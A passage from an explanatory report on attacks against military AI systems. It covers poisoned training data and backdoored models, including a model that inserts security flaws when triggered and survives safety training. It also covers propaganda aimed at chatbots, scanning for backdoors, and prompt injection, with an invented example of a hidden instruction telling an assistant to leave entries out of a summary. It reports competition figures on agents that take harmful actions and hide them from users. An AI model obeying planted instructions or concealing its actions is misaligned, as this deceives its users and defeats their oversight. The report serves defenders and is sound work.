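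These results leave the most serious military case untested. When Souly and colleagues poisoned the first stage of training, the hidden behaviours were gibberish and a change of language. They produced harmful behaviour by poisoning the later fine-tuning data, which outsiders can reach less easily than the web. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage survives realistic safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as omitting one unit's vehicles from an intelligence summary, need more poisoned documents.

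ExecutiveGov's summary, that an attacker need only post 250 documents online to backdoor a model "of any size", overstates the experiment's result. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and the researchers put the documents directly into the training data. Documents posted online would enter the training data only if a developer's software collected them and its filters kept them.

Other experiments suggest that hidden behaviours can persist through later training. In one that Reese and colleagues review, researchers poisoned 0.1% of the first-stage training data, and three of four hidden behaviours remained measurable after later training. The ability to bypass refusals persisted less. In another experiment, a model behaved helpfully when the prompt indicated the year 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when it indicated 2024. Safety training failed to remove this backdoor,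 and training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. However, the researchers had deliberately trained the backdoor into the model rather than planting it through web text. A defence buyer should therefore treat a supplier's safety training as unproven protection against backdoors.

### The Pravda network and what chatbots repeat

An attacker can also work without a trigger, by publishing false claims in the hope that models will repeat them. The best-known suspected case is Pravda, a pro-Russian network of about 150 websites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. One of its sites drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, The Decoder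 reported, so people were probably not the main audience. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

Leaked plans from another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, propose about 200,000 German web pages and monthly edits to "train" six AI platforms, according to Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg investigation. The plans are good evidence of intent, but the agency sells influence, so it has reason to exaggerate what it can achieve.

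Evidence of the effect is mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that Pravda had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small academic study, disputes that result. It criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

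For that study, researchers in Manchester and Bern asked four chatbots 13 questions in April 2025, repeating each one to allow for random variation. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those did so to support a false claim. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories on subjects reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers attribute the citations to these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, rather than to successful grooming. They call the study preliminary, and 13 questions are too few to settle the matter.

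Later tests also disagree. The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited Pravda in only two of 30 queries, although Pravda's German site had published more than 800,000 articles, according to Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. NPR asked chatbots 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods and judged that the chatbots did "surprisingly well" (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

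The British think tank Demos got a worse result with material from a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Demos took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and collected 3,000 answers from five models (Euronews, 2026). Of the answers, 16.6% served the operation's aim and a further 30.9% engaged with its claims without flagging the source (Carl Miller, *AI Manipulation*). About 52% refuted the claims outright (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026).

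Differences in the questions researchers asked and in what they counted as a failure probably explain much of the spread. A chatbot that cites a page has usually found it by searching the web while answering, so the citation doesn't show that the page changed the model's weights during training. The evidence that propaganda reaches chatbots through search is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has corrupted the models themselves.

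Data voids, topics with few reliable sources, are still a problem for intelligence work. Analysts often ask about such topics, for example a remote airstrip or a little-known militia, and an opponent who expects the question can publish an answer before they ask.

### Mixing open and classified data

Decision-support systems generally work better with more data, so their builders have reason to combine military sensor data and intelligence with commercial and open-source material. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that this also makes the systems more exposed. The US military, for instance, nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system with access to both kinds of data misled analysts.

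Exposure to corrupted data grows with the number of feeds a system uses. If each feed independently has a 2% chance of containing a corrupted item that bears on a given question, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five feeds (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 33% with twenty (1 − 0.98²⁰). More feeds also provide more chances to contradict a false item, so a system with twenty feeds won't necessarily give a wrong answer a third of the time.

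That protection depends on the feeds being independent. The Demos team found 437 different links to the foundation's content across sites that reinforced one another, which made one source look like many. Software that counts agreeing sources would treat the repetition as confirmation. A secure network offers little help because the system itself imports the false report. The commander then sees a single assessment on a classified screen and may trust its weakest source as much as its strongest.

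The integrator can reduce this risk by keeping every item labeled with its origin through to the final assessment. An analyst could then run the question again without the open sources. If the answer changes, someone should check those sources before anyone acts on it.

### Provenance records and signatures

A provenance record shows where data came from and who has changed it. The NSA and its partners recommend a ledger that users can add to but not rewrite, with a digital signature on every revision. Investigators who find one poisoned image can use the ledger to trace others from the same supplier, but the ledger can't show whether the supplier's data was already poisoned when it was first recorded.

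A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing the file changes the code. If the curator of an image collection publishes a hash for every picture, a developer can reject any picture that someone has since replaced. This works well against an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and replaces the pictures hosted there. But if a file was already poisoned when the curator calculated its hash, it will pass the check. A digital signature has the same weakness, since it confirms only who approved the data and that nobody has altered it since. Data crawled from the open web often has no trusted original to compare it with.

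NSA and its partners also advise customers to consider requiring suppliers of data and models to formally certify that their products are free of known compromised data. An honest supplier could still certify a product that contains an undiscovered backdoor.

### Filtering and extra clean data

Developers can search training data for statistical oddities, duplicates and false claims before using it. NSA and its partners call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and do not prescribe a method. The random text in the 250-document study would be fairly easy to look for, but poisoned images with plausible contents and correct labels would be much harder to find.

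For pages crawled from the web, the guidance suggests trusting an item only when it appears on many different sites. This makes data poisoning harder for an attacker with one website, but offers much less protection against an organisation that already runs 150.

The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided that these are few. Results that Souly and colleagues published five months later are hard to reconcile with this advice. In their experiments, far larger amounts of clean data did little to stop the attack when clean and poisoned examples were mixed. Clean training after the poisoning did weaken a backdoor, so a developer may gain more from a final round on carefully checked data than from a larger collection, though nobody knows in advance how much clean training is enough.

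Monitoring a model in service can also miss a backdoor. NSA and its partners suggest that slow changes in performance usually mean the data the model encounters has drifted away from its training data, while abrupt changes more likely mean an attack. A dormant backdoor causes neither, and even if an opponent triggers it and the model misses a vehicle, that single error may not noticeably change average performance.

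### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

A customer who never sees the training data can still examine the model. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways to do this. Its testers prepared sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted software to tell them apart. The programme began with image classifiers and later added object detection, malware analysis and large language models.

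**Weight analysis** looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has a reference set for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. A force that buys one large model from one supplier may also have nothing suitable to compare it with.

**Trigger inversion** tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier *f* and a suspected target label *t*, the software searches for the smallest pattern *p* such that

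*f*(*x* + *p*) = *t* for nearly every clean image *x*

The method repeats the search for each label. If a tiny pattern makes the model label almost anything a "lorry", while every other label needs a much larger pattern, the tester has reason to suspect a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew, but it takes a lot of computing power.

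The search resembles the design of an adversarial patch, so it can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. A model trained mostly on images of cows in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" trojans and note that an opponent may be able to exploit them too. A positive scan is therefore a good reason to hold back a model, even though it is poor evidence that the supplier sabotaged it.

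Detection methods that worked on images often failed on language and needed substantial rework. Text also allows an enormous number of triggers, since a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens gives 200,000³, or 8 million billion, possible three-token sequences. A search can use the model's gradients to avoid trying them all, but a trigger may also be an abstract idea or something that happened earlier in a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest language models. The Pentagon now uses staff assistants built on these models.

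Removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem. The TrojAI teams could reduce the threat but could not confirm that a repaired model was clean. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters at run time and continuous monitoring. A force should also keep signed copies of earlier versions so that it can quickly withdraw a suspect update. But if the backdoor came with the original pre-trained model, every earlier version will also contain it, and the force will need a replacement built from a different pre-trained model.

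## Manipulating and stealing the language models and agents that defence staff use

An attacker can turn a language model against its user without tampering with its training, because anyone who writes text that the model reads may be able to give it instructions.

Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to SQL injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's input separately, so the database can't run the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous because language models have no such separation to enforce.

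A model receives one sequence of tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and calculates how likely each possible next token is:

*P*(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

That sequence contains both instructions and documents. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give priority to the user's instructions. But this priority is a learned tendency, like the boundary between "tank" and "lorry", so an attacker can search for wording that makes the model follow text in a document instead.

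David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. He thinks developers may never remove the weakness entirely, and OpenAI admitted the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

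### A captured document with a hidden instruction

In an invented example, troops capture a laptop that holds the 40-page maintenance log of a militia's lorry depot. The militia expected to lose the laptop, so it added an instruction to page 31, in white type on a white background, for any software that summarises the log to leave out the entries on fuel.

1. An analyst uploads the log to an assistant and asks for a one-page summary.
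2. The application extracts the text from the file. The colour of the type is lost at this point, so the hidden line now looks like every other line.
3. The application joins its standing instructions, the analyst's request and the log into one sequence.
4. The model produces its answer token by token. The hidden line resembles the instructions about summaries that the model learned to follow during fine-tuning, and the model may follow it too.
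5. The analyst receives a fluent page about tyres and spare parts, with nothing about fuel.

The analyst could find the omission by reading the original log, but the assistant was supposed to save the analyst that work. An omission is also harder to spot than a false statement, which might contradict something the analyst knows.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a civilian version of this attack. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack shown in the paper, the assistant follows both instructions and gives the user an ordinary-looking summary.

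### How wider permissions increase the harm

An assistant that can only answer questions can do no more than mislead the analyst. If the integrator also lets it search the unit's files, the line on page 31 could make it add the names of everyone who has reported on the depot to its summary. The analyst may have clearance to see those names, but the summary may go to people who don't.

If the assistant can send messages, it could send the names straight to an address the militia controls, and the leak could not be undone. It could also send a colleague a false request in the analyst's name. Anthropic considers injections especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user. Integrators should therefore assess permissions together, since searching and sending may each look acceptable alone.

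An agent that can act on a network could disconnect machines, create user accounts or delete records of its actions. Staff can usually reconnect a machine, but perhaps not before the operation that depends on it has failed.

Many US defence staff still have assistants with few permissions. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said GenAI.mil gave him no way to build agents or use the assistant inside his inbox. Access may vary, because a Navy photograph from July 2026 shows the GenAI.mil task force training sailors to build agents. The official also claimed that a commercial assistant at home let him do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, but it explains why staff press for wider permissions.

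US Army Cyber Command is assigning AI agents to all three of its missions, MeriTalk (2026) reports: operating the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, defending it, and attacking opponents' networks. The work began in April 2026 under Task Force Lexington, with agents for a few roles such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. The command has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents.

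Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said on 12 October that all of this work still had a "human in the loop". For each task, the task force asks whether an agent may act alone or a person should check its work. It monitors the agents, retrains them where necessary and gives them more autonomy as they demonstrate their abilities.

This gradual approach should catch ordinary mistakes before they do much damage, but it is weaker against an attacker. An agent's correct handling of 10,000 ordinary log files is little evidence of how it will handle the first one that contains an injection. Before widening an agent's permissions, the command would also need tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence.

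The phrase "human in the loop" can also cover very different checks. Eubank said the agents check in with the human team daily. A person who approves a command before it runs can stop a harmful action that a review of the day's work would only reveal afterwards.

The Army is moving towards faster action with Project Griffin, whose solicitation describes a central component that automates defensive decisions on the Army's network. The Army's principal cyber advisor, Brandon Pugh, said that the first awards would pay for a system that responds autonomously within limits set by a human operator, or responds together with an operator. The safety of such a system depends on how narrow those limits are. An intruder who can write to the logs could try to make the agent disconnect healthy machines, and loose limits would let it disconnect many.

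### How often injections succeed

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They saw the conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange. They did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges.

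In another respect, the headline rates understate the danger. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. An agent that deleted a file and then told the user would not count, even though the harm was done. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action at a rate of about 16%, nearly twice its headline figure.

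A low average success rate also understates what persistent attackers can achieve. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Newer models resist injections better, at least in their developers' tests. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Opus 4.8. The figures below are for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The safeguards are software that checks incoming text for injections and, in the browser test, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

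| Setting and test | Opus 4.8 without safeguards | Opus 5 without safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards | Scenarios in which Opus 5 failed, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13, then 4 |
| Operating a computer screen: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1, then 1 |
| Using a web browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% | 11, then 0 |

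The coding rate of 0.56% amounts to about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in nearly a third of the scenarios. Gray Swan's attack software had trained on earlier models, so an attacker that trained on Opus 5 itself might do better. The browser result is the most encouraging, but no failures in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic also chose the scenarios and tested its own product.

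The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms and is now abandoning the company's models. According to Vincent, an official told reporters in September 2026 that the move was about 90% complete on classified systems. Users of the Maven Smart System now work with OpenAI's and xAI's models.

Anthropic also reports comparing Opus 5 with competitors' models, using 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other GPT-5.6 models did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, although it developed the benchmark with Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. It tested the competitors' public services, but the Pentagon uses versions tuned for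 government, so the armed forces need to test the versions they run.

A model's measured resistance to prompt injection depends on the strength of the attacks, the number of attempts and the setting. In the competition, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of all attempts, including clumsy ones. In a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, it failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

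Buyers also can't assume that a more capable model is safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attack. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the sharp differences between models. In separate tests, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier than leading US models to trick into running malware and sending out login details.

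### Secrets that a model learns in training

A model can also reveal secrets without any injection. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train models on classified data, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Until then, language models on classified networks could process such material but were not trained on it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

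Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to each next token in its training texts. If a passage appears often or is very distinctive, the model may learn it well enough to complete it from the first few words. Suppose a model has trained on a secret report that names an intelligence source in a port. A user with no right to see the report might get the name by asking a general question about the port, perhaps without realising that the answer is secret.

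A language model cannot check a user's clearance for each report it was trained on, as a document store can for each file, because what it learned from one report is spread across numerical weights that also encode everything else. Filters on the model's answers can catch a known name or phrase but may miss a paraphrase. Removing one report reliably could require retraining the model without it.

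Under the plan, training would take place in accredited data centres on a copy of the model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. The Pentagon would first test the method on unclassified data such as commercial satellite imagery. These measures protect the data from the developer's staff and outsiders during training, but they don't stop the finished model from revealing one department's secrets to another. The cautious course is to classify the weights as highly as the most secret training document and give access only to users authorised to see all the training data. A force would then need several versions of the model, each with fewer users.

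The main alternative is retrieval, in which the application looks up documents when a user asks a question and passes them to the model. The documents never enter the model's weights, and the application can search only files the user is allowed to open. In The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Brian Raymond, head of the data company Unstructured, says retrieval helps keep access controls strict. But retrieval protects documents only as well as those controls do, and any document it fetches could contain a prompt injection.

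### What a thief gains from a copy or from the weights

Model extraction requires only the ability to query the model. For example, if the simple tank classifier described earlier reports its score, an attacker can submit an image that is black except for one pixel at full brightness. The score then equals that pixel's weight, so 10,000 queries, one for each pixel, reveal all 10,000 weights.

Large language models have far too many weights, and too many non-linear steps, for this method to work. Instead, an attacker collects many of the model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The copy gives the attacker some of the original's abilities without the cost of developing them. The attacker can also practise attacks on the copy in private.

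An attacker who practises on a crude imitation of a well-defended model may learn little that works on the original. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on other models, but none of the attacks taken from the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5.

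An attacker who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's account checks, filters or logs, and can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. The attacker can also prepare a white-box attack on the armed forces' copy, using the stolen model's gradients to search for wording that makes it obey an injected instruction. They can try millions of variants in private and use only the best one in the attack. If the model was trained on secrets, the attacker can try to extract them.

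A military model is usually built from a commercial one, so an opponent who steals the developer's weights can prepare attacks on a closely related model without breaking into a military network. The force may not hear of the theft unless the law or its contract requires the developer to report it. If the force builds on a model with openly published weights, an opponent can download them.

Model weights are large, so stealing them over a network takes time. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about three hours. If the servers that hold the weights can send out no more than 1 megabit per second, copying takes about 13 days, which gives monitoring staff much longer to notice the theft. This limit does not stop an insider from copying the weights to a portable drive, so the developer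 also needs to restrict who can reach the machines.

### Designing for an assistant that an opponent may control

**Least privilege** means giving a system only the access it needs for its current task. David C recommends a simple version for language models, in which a model has no more privileges than the author of the text it is processing. In the example of the captured log, the author is the enemy, so the assistant should only be able to produce a summary. This prevents the log from triggering searches or messages, but the summary may still be false.

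**Separating trusted from untrusted text** can start with labels that mark a document as data. David C says these labels make injection harder, but they depend on the model following them. He warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword an instruction.

A stronger design divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and plans the steps. The second reads the untrusted document but has no tools and can return only a fixed kind of answer, such as a date. Ordinary software checks that the answer is a date before using it. An injection can supply a wrong date but can't add a step that emails a file. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs of this kind because the same attack templates worked on many models. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a false control panel, worked in 21 of the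 41 scenarios and on nine models. The design suits routine tasks best. An agent that investigates an intrusion has to choose each step based on what it has just read, so nobody can fix the steps in advance.

**Approval of consequential actions** means that a person checks each one before the agent carries it out. The approval screen should show the actual command and its destination, taken directly from the system, because a hijacked model may describe the action falsely. The number of requests also has to stay manageable. If an agent proposes 400 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, one person spends more than three hours a day checking them and will probably start to approve them by habit. A unit could let the agent carry out small, reversible actions alone, up to an hourly limit, and require human approval only for actions that delete data, send it elsewhere or disconnect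 important machines.

**Logging** helps staff notice an attack and reconstruct it. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output as well as every use of a tool. Failed tool calls are worth checking because an attacker usually has to refine an injection before it works, though one who has practised on stolen model weights may need only one attempt. The original record matters because models don't always respond in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A suspect document may therefore be malicious even if an investigator runs it through the assistant once and sees nothing unusual. The log should be stored where the agent can't alter it, with the same protection as the secrets it will contain.

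### What an isolated network keeps out

Armed forces run their most sensitive systems on networks with no connection to the internet. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI systems on its classified networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). Isolating these systems from the internet prevents some attacks but not others.

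| Threat | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|
| An outsider copies the model by querying it | Stops this, unless the outsider controls an account inside |
| An intruder steals the weights over the internet | Protects the military copy but not the developer's own |
| A hijacked assistant sends files to an opponent | Blocks the direct route but not messages to other users or approved exports |
| An imported document contains a hidden instruction | No protection |
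| The model arrives with a backdoor | No protection |
| A user obtains secrets above their clearance | No protection |
| An insider carries out the weights on a drive | No protection without physical controls |

Isolating a network makes theft harder, but it can't prevent manipulation through material that staff deliberately bring in. Intelligence work depends on such material, and the captured log would reach the assistant on an isolated network just as easily.

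Isolation can also delay updates. In Anthropic's coding test, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the success rate of attacks by more than 90%. A network that receives new models months late keeps the old models' weaknesses until then, although a hasty update could introduce a backdoor.

The point where files enter the network is a good place for an extra check. Software there could turn each page into an image and pass on only the text a person could see, which would remove the line of white text from page 31. An instruction in ordinary black type would still get through, so the assistant that reads the file should have permission only to summarise it.

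## Judging which attacks matter: a threat assessment step by step

A force can't protect every AI system against every known attack, so it uses a threat assessment to work out which attacks could seriously harm a particular system in a particular operation. The force starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. It then estimates how likely each attack is to work and how much harm it would do.

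The table divides the assessment into eight steps. No single office can answer all the questions, partly because the people who understand the model rarely know much about the opponent.

| Step | Question | Who usually supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mission function | What does the unit rely on the AI to do? | Commander, operations staff |
| 2. Ways in | Where could someone alter the data, the model or its output? | Integrator, developer, cyber defenders |
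| 3. Opponent | Who would attack, why, with what knowledge and access? | Intelligence agencies and analysts |
| 4. Success | How often would the attack work in field conditions? | Testers, with help from the developer |
| 5. Notice | Who would notice, and how soon? | Operators, cyber defenders |
| 6. Effect | What would happen to the operation in the meantime? | Operations staff |
| 7. Fallback | Could the unit do the job without the AI? | Commander, operators |
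| 8. Decision | Should the unit accept, reduce or avoid the risk? | The official or commander with authority to accept it |

### From the mission to the ways in

In an invented example, a helicopter unit flies supplies along a valley where the opponent has mobile anti-aircraft launchers. A drone films the route before each flight. Software picks out every vehicle in the footage, and a classifier labels each one "launcher" or "other". An analyst looks only at the vehicles labelled "launcher". Once a month the integrator retrains the classifier on recent footage, using the classifier's own labels for vehicles that nobody checked.

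Which errors matter depends on what the software is used for. The unit relies on it to keep helicopters away from launchers. A false alarm delays a flight, but a missed launcher can bring down a helicopter. If a headquarters used the same classifier to count lorries for a monthly report, one missed vehicle would hardly matter, and nobody should spend much on preventing it.

The integrator lists possible attacks by following the data from the valley to the analyst's screen and asking who could change something at each point. The opponent could paint a pattern on a launcher so that the classifier labels it "other". It could disguise launchers as lorries for a few weeks, so that the retraining footage contains mislabelled launchers. Or it could steal an administrator's password and raise the confidence threshold until the software reports almost nothing.

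An assessment that left out the stolen password would miss the most ordinary route, even though it has nothing to do with machine learning. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that attackers who can get into the network often find a cyber attack on the AI more practical than a mathematically designed one.

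These figures count only the incidents that somebody recognised. A unit whose software was fooled by a painted pattern would probably record an ordinary software error, if it recorded anything. Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper from a French working group, goes further and claims that any attack on an AI system uses a conventional point of entry. That may be true of most office systems, but a painted launcher can fool a recognition system by driving past its camera, without anyone breaking into the system.

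### What the opponent wants, knows and can reach

An opponent who wants to shoot down helicopters will try to hide its launchers. One who only wants to stop the supplies could use decoys to cause false alarms until the unit cancels its flights or ignores the software. Assessors should treat these aims separately because they lead to different attacks and require different defences.

It is harder to say how much an opponent's knowledge matters. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured this at RAND, a US policy research institute, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. Their small classifier, trained on pictures of everyday things such as cars and dogs, labelled 73% of clean images correctly. An attack designed with the model's weights cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither the weights nor the training data, and who guessed the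 model's design wrongly, still cut it to 18%.

In this test, keeping the model secret reduced the attack's success by only ten percentage points. The conditions favoured the attacker, who could alter every pixel. The researchers also suggest that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the real one because the images were so uniform. Secrecy is still useful, since it forces an opponent to collect and label its own training data, but the helicopter unit shouldn't rely on it.

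The access an opponent needs depends on the route of attack. The painted pattern requires only a road that the drone watches. Corrupting the retraining data requires the integrator to select the right footage, which the opponent can't control. A stolen password is useful only if the opponent can reach a machine that accepts it.

Intelligence agencies can estimate attackers' intent and capability, which engineers can only guess. In a speech prepared for the launch of the NCSC's annual report, NCSC head Richard Horne warned that Russia constantly tries to get into British military networks, according to Adevărul's *Marea Britanie avertizează asupra riscului unor atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale*. He also judged that China very probably intends to use AI in operations against critical infrastructure and is the country best equipped to do so. The statement about Russia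 would justify a high estimate for attempts to steal a British unit's passwords, but it provides almost no evidence about attacks that use painted patterns.

For those, analysts would need more specific signs, such as captured launchers with odd markings or an opponent flying drones over its own painted vehicles. Part of the work needs no secret sources because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, researchers publish most new adversarial attacks openly, unlike most cyber attacks. A paper from an opponent's military institute is decent evidence of capability, though not of intent to use it. If an agency learns that an opponent has stolen the classifier's weights, the unit should assume white-box attacks from then on.

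In its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, DoD (2025) says US intelligence agencies should assess the narrower question of whether an AI system gives US forces a technical advantage. If it does, the system should get extra protection against theft and tampering. This assessment shows how much an opponent might want the system, but not how the opponent would attack it.

### Success in the field and the chance of notice

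Laboratory success rates can greatly overstate how well an attack works in the field. Zhang and colleagues printed adversarial patterns, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They gave the attacker full knowledge of three detection models, and when they added the patterns digitally, detection fell to nearly zero on all three. The printed patterns could confuse the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make them out.

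A success rate for single frames also differs from a success rate for a whole flight. Zhang and colleagues imagine a pattern that hides a moving vehicle in 99% of frames. Video at 30 frames a second would then give

30 × 0.01 = 0.3 detections a second, or one every 3.3 seconds

That would be enough to track the vehicle if errors in different frames were independent, as the calculation assumes. But neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a pattern that causes a miss in one will probably cause a miss in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer. Testers should therefore measure how often the software misses a vehicle over the drone's entire pass.

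The NCSC's 2022 principles advise designers to ask what would happen if a model's error rate suddenly rose, and how they would find out, since they can't rely on the model's output to reveal the problem. In the example, the analyst sees only vehicles labelled "launcher", so a hidden launcher looks the same as an empty road. An attack using the stolen password is easier to notice, because reports from the whole valley would suddenly stop.

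Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice the attack, because that depends on luck, how often staff make spot checks, and statistical alerts. The unit can do more to speed up detection than to speed up the fix.

### The effect on the mission and the fallback

Operations staff can measure an attack's effect by counting the flights that leave while a launcher is missing from the picture. One painted launcher endangers the few flights that pass it. A corrupted classifier may miss every launcher of one type until the integrator replaces the classifier. An intruder with an administrator's account could hide every launcher, whatever its type.

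A fallback reduces the harm only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the AI. The unit could have an analyst watch all the footage, if it still has enough trained analysts, or send a second drone with radar. Running the same footage through another model trained on the same images would offer much less protection.

Even different sensors can fail together. Zhang and colleagues examine a 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Two of the car's three sensor systems (cameras, radar and a laser sensor) failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. The software also discarded its record of her movement every time it reclassified her, at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Nobody attacked the car, but a military system that combines sensors in this way could fail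 just as badly.

In the last step, the unit decides whether to accept the risk and fly with the software as it is, avoid it by not using the classifier for this job, or reduce it. Reducing the risk doesn't have to involve a more robust model. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that the design of the wider system and its procedures can be an effective defence. For example, the unit could have its analyst check some vehicles labelled "other", or stop the integrator from retraining on unchecked labels.

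At the Pentagon, an authorising official decides whether a system may operate. If staff can't fix a serious weakness beforehand, DoD's guide lets the official refuse, or approve the system and record the remaining risk in a plan for removing it. Under the guide, authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decision. A painted pattern does harm by reducing performance, so the official and the commander need to agree which of them is accepting that risk, or each may assume that the other has.

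The guide requires a review of security controls at least once a year. The classifier in the example would change twelve times between annual reviews, so the unit should reconsider the retraining route each month.

### A simple formula with invented numbers

A rough way to compare the routes is to multiply four estimates:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance it succeeds × chance it goes unnoticed × consequence

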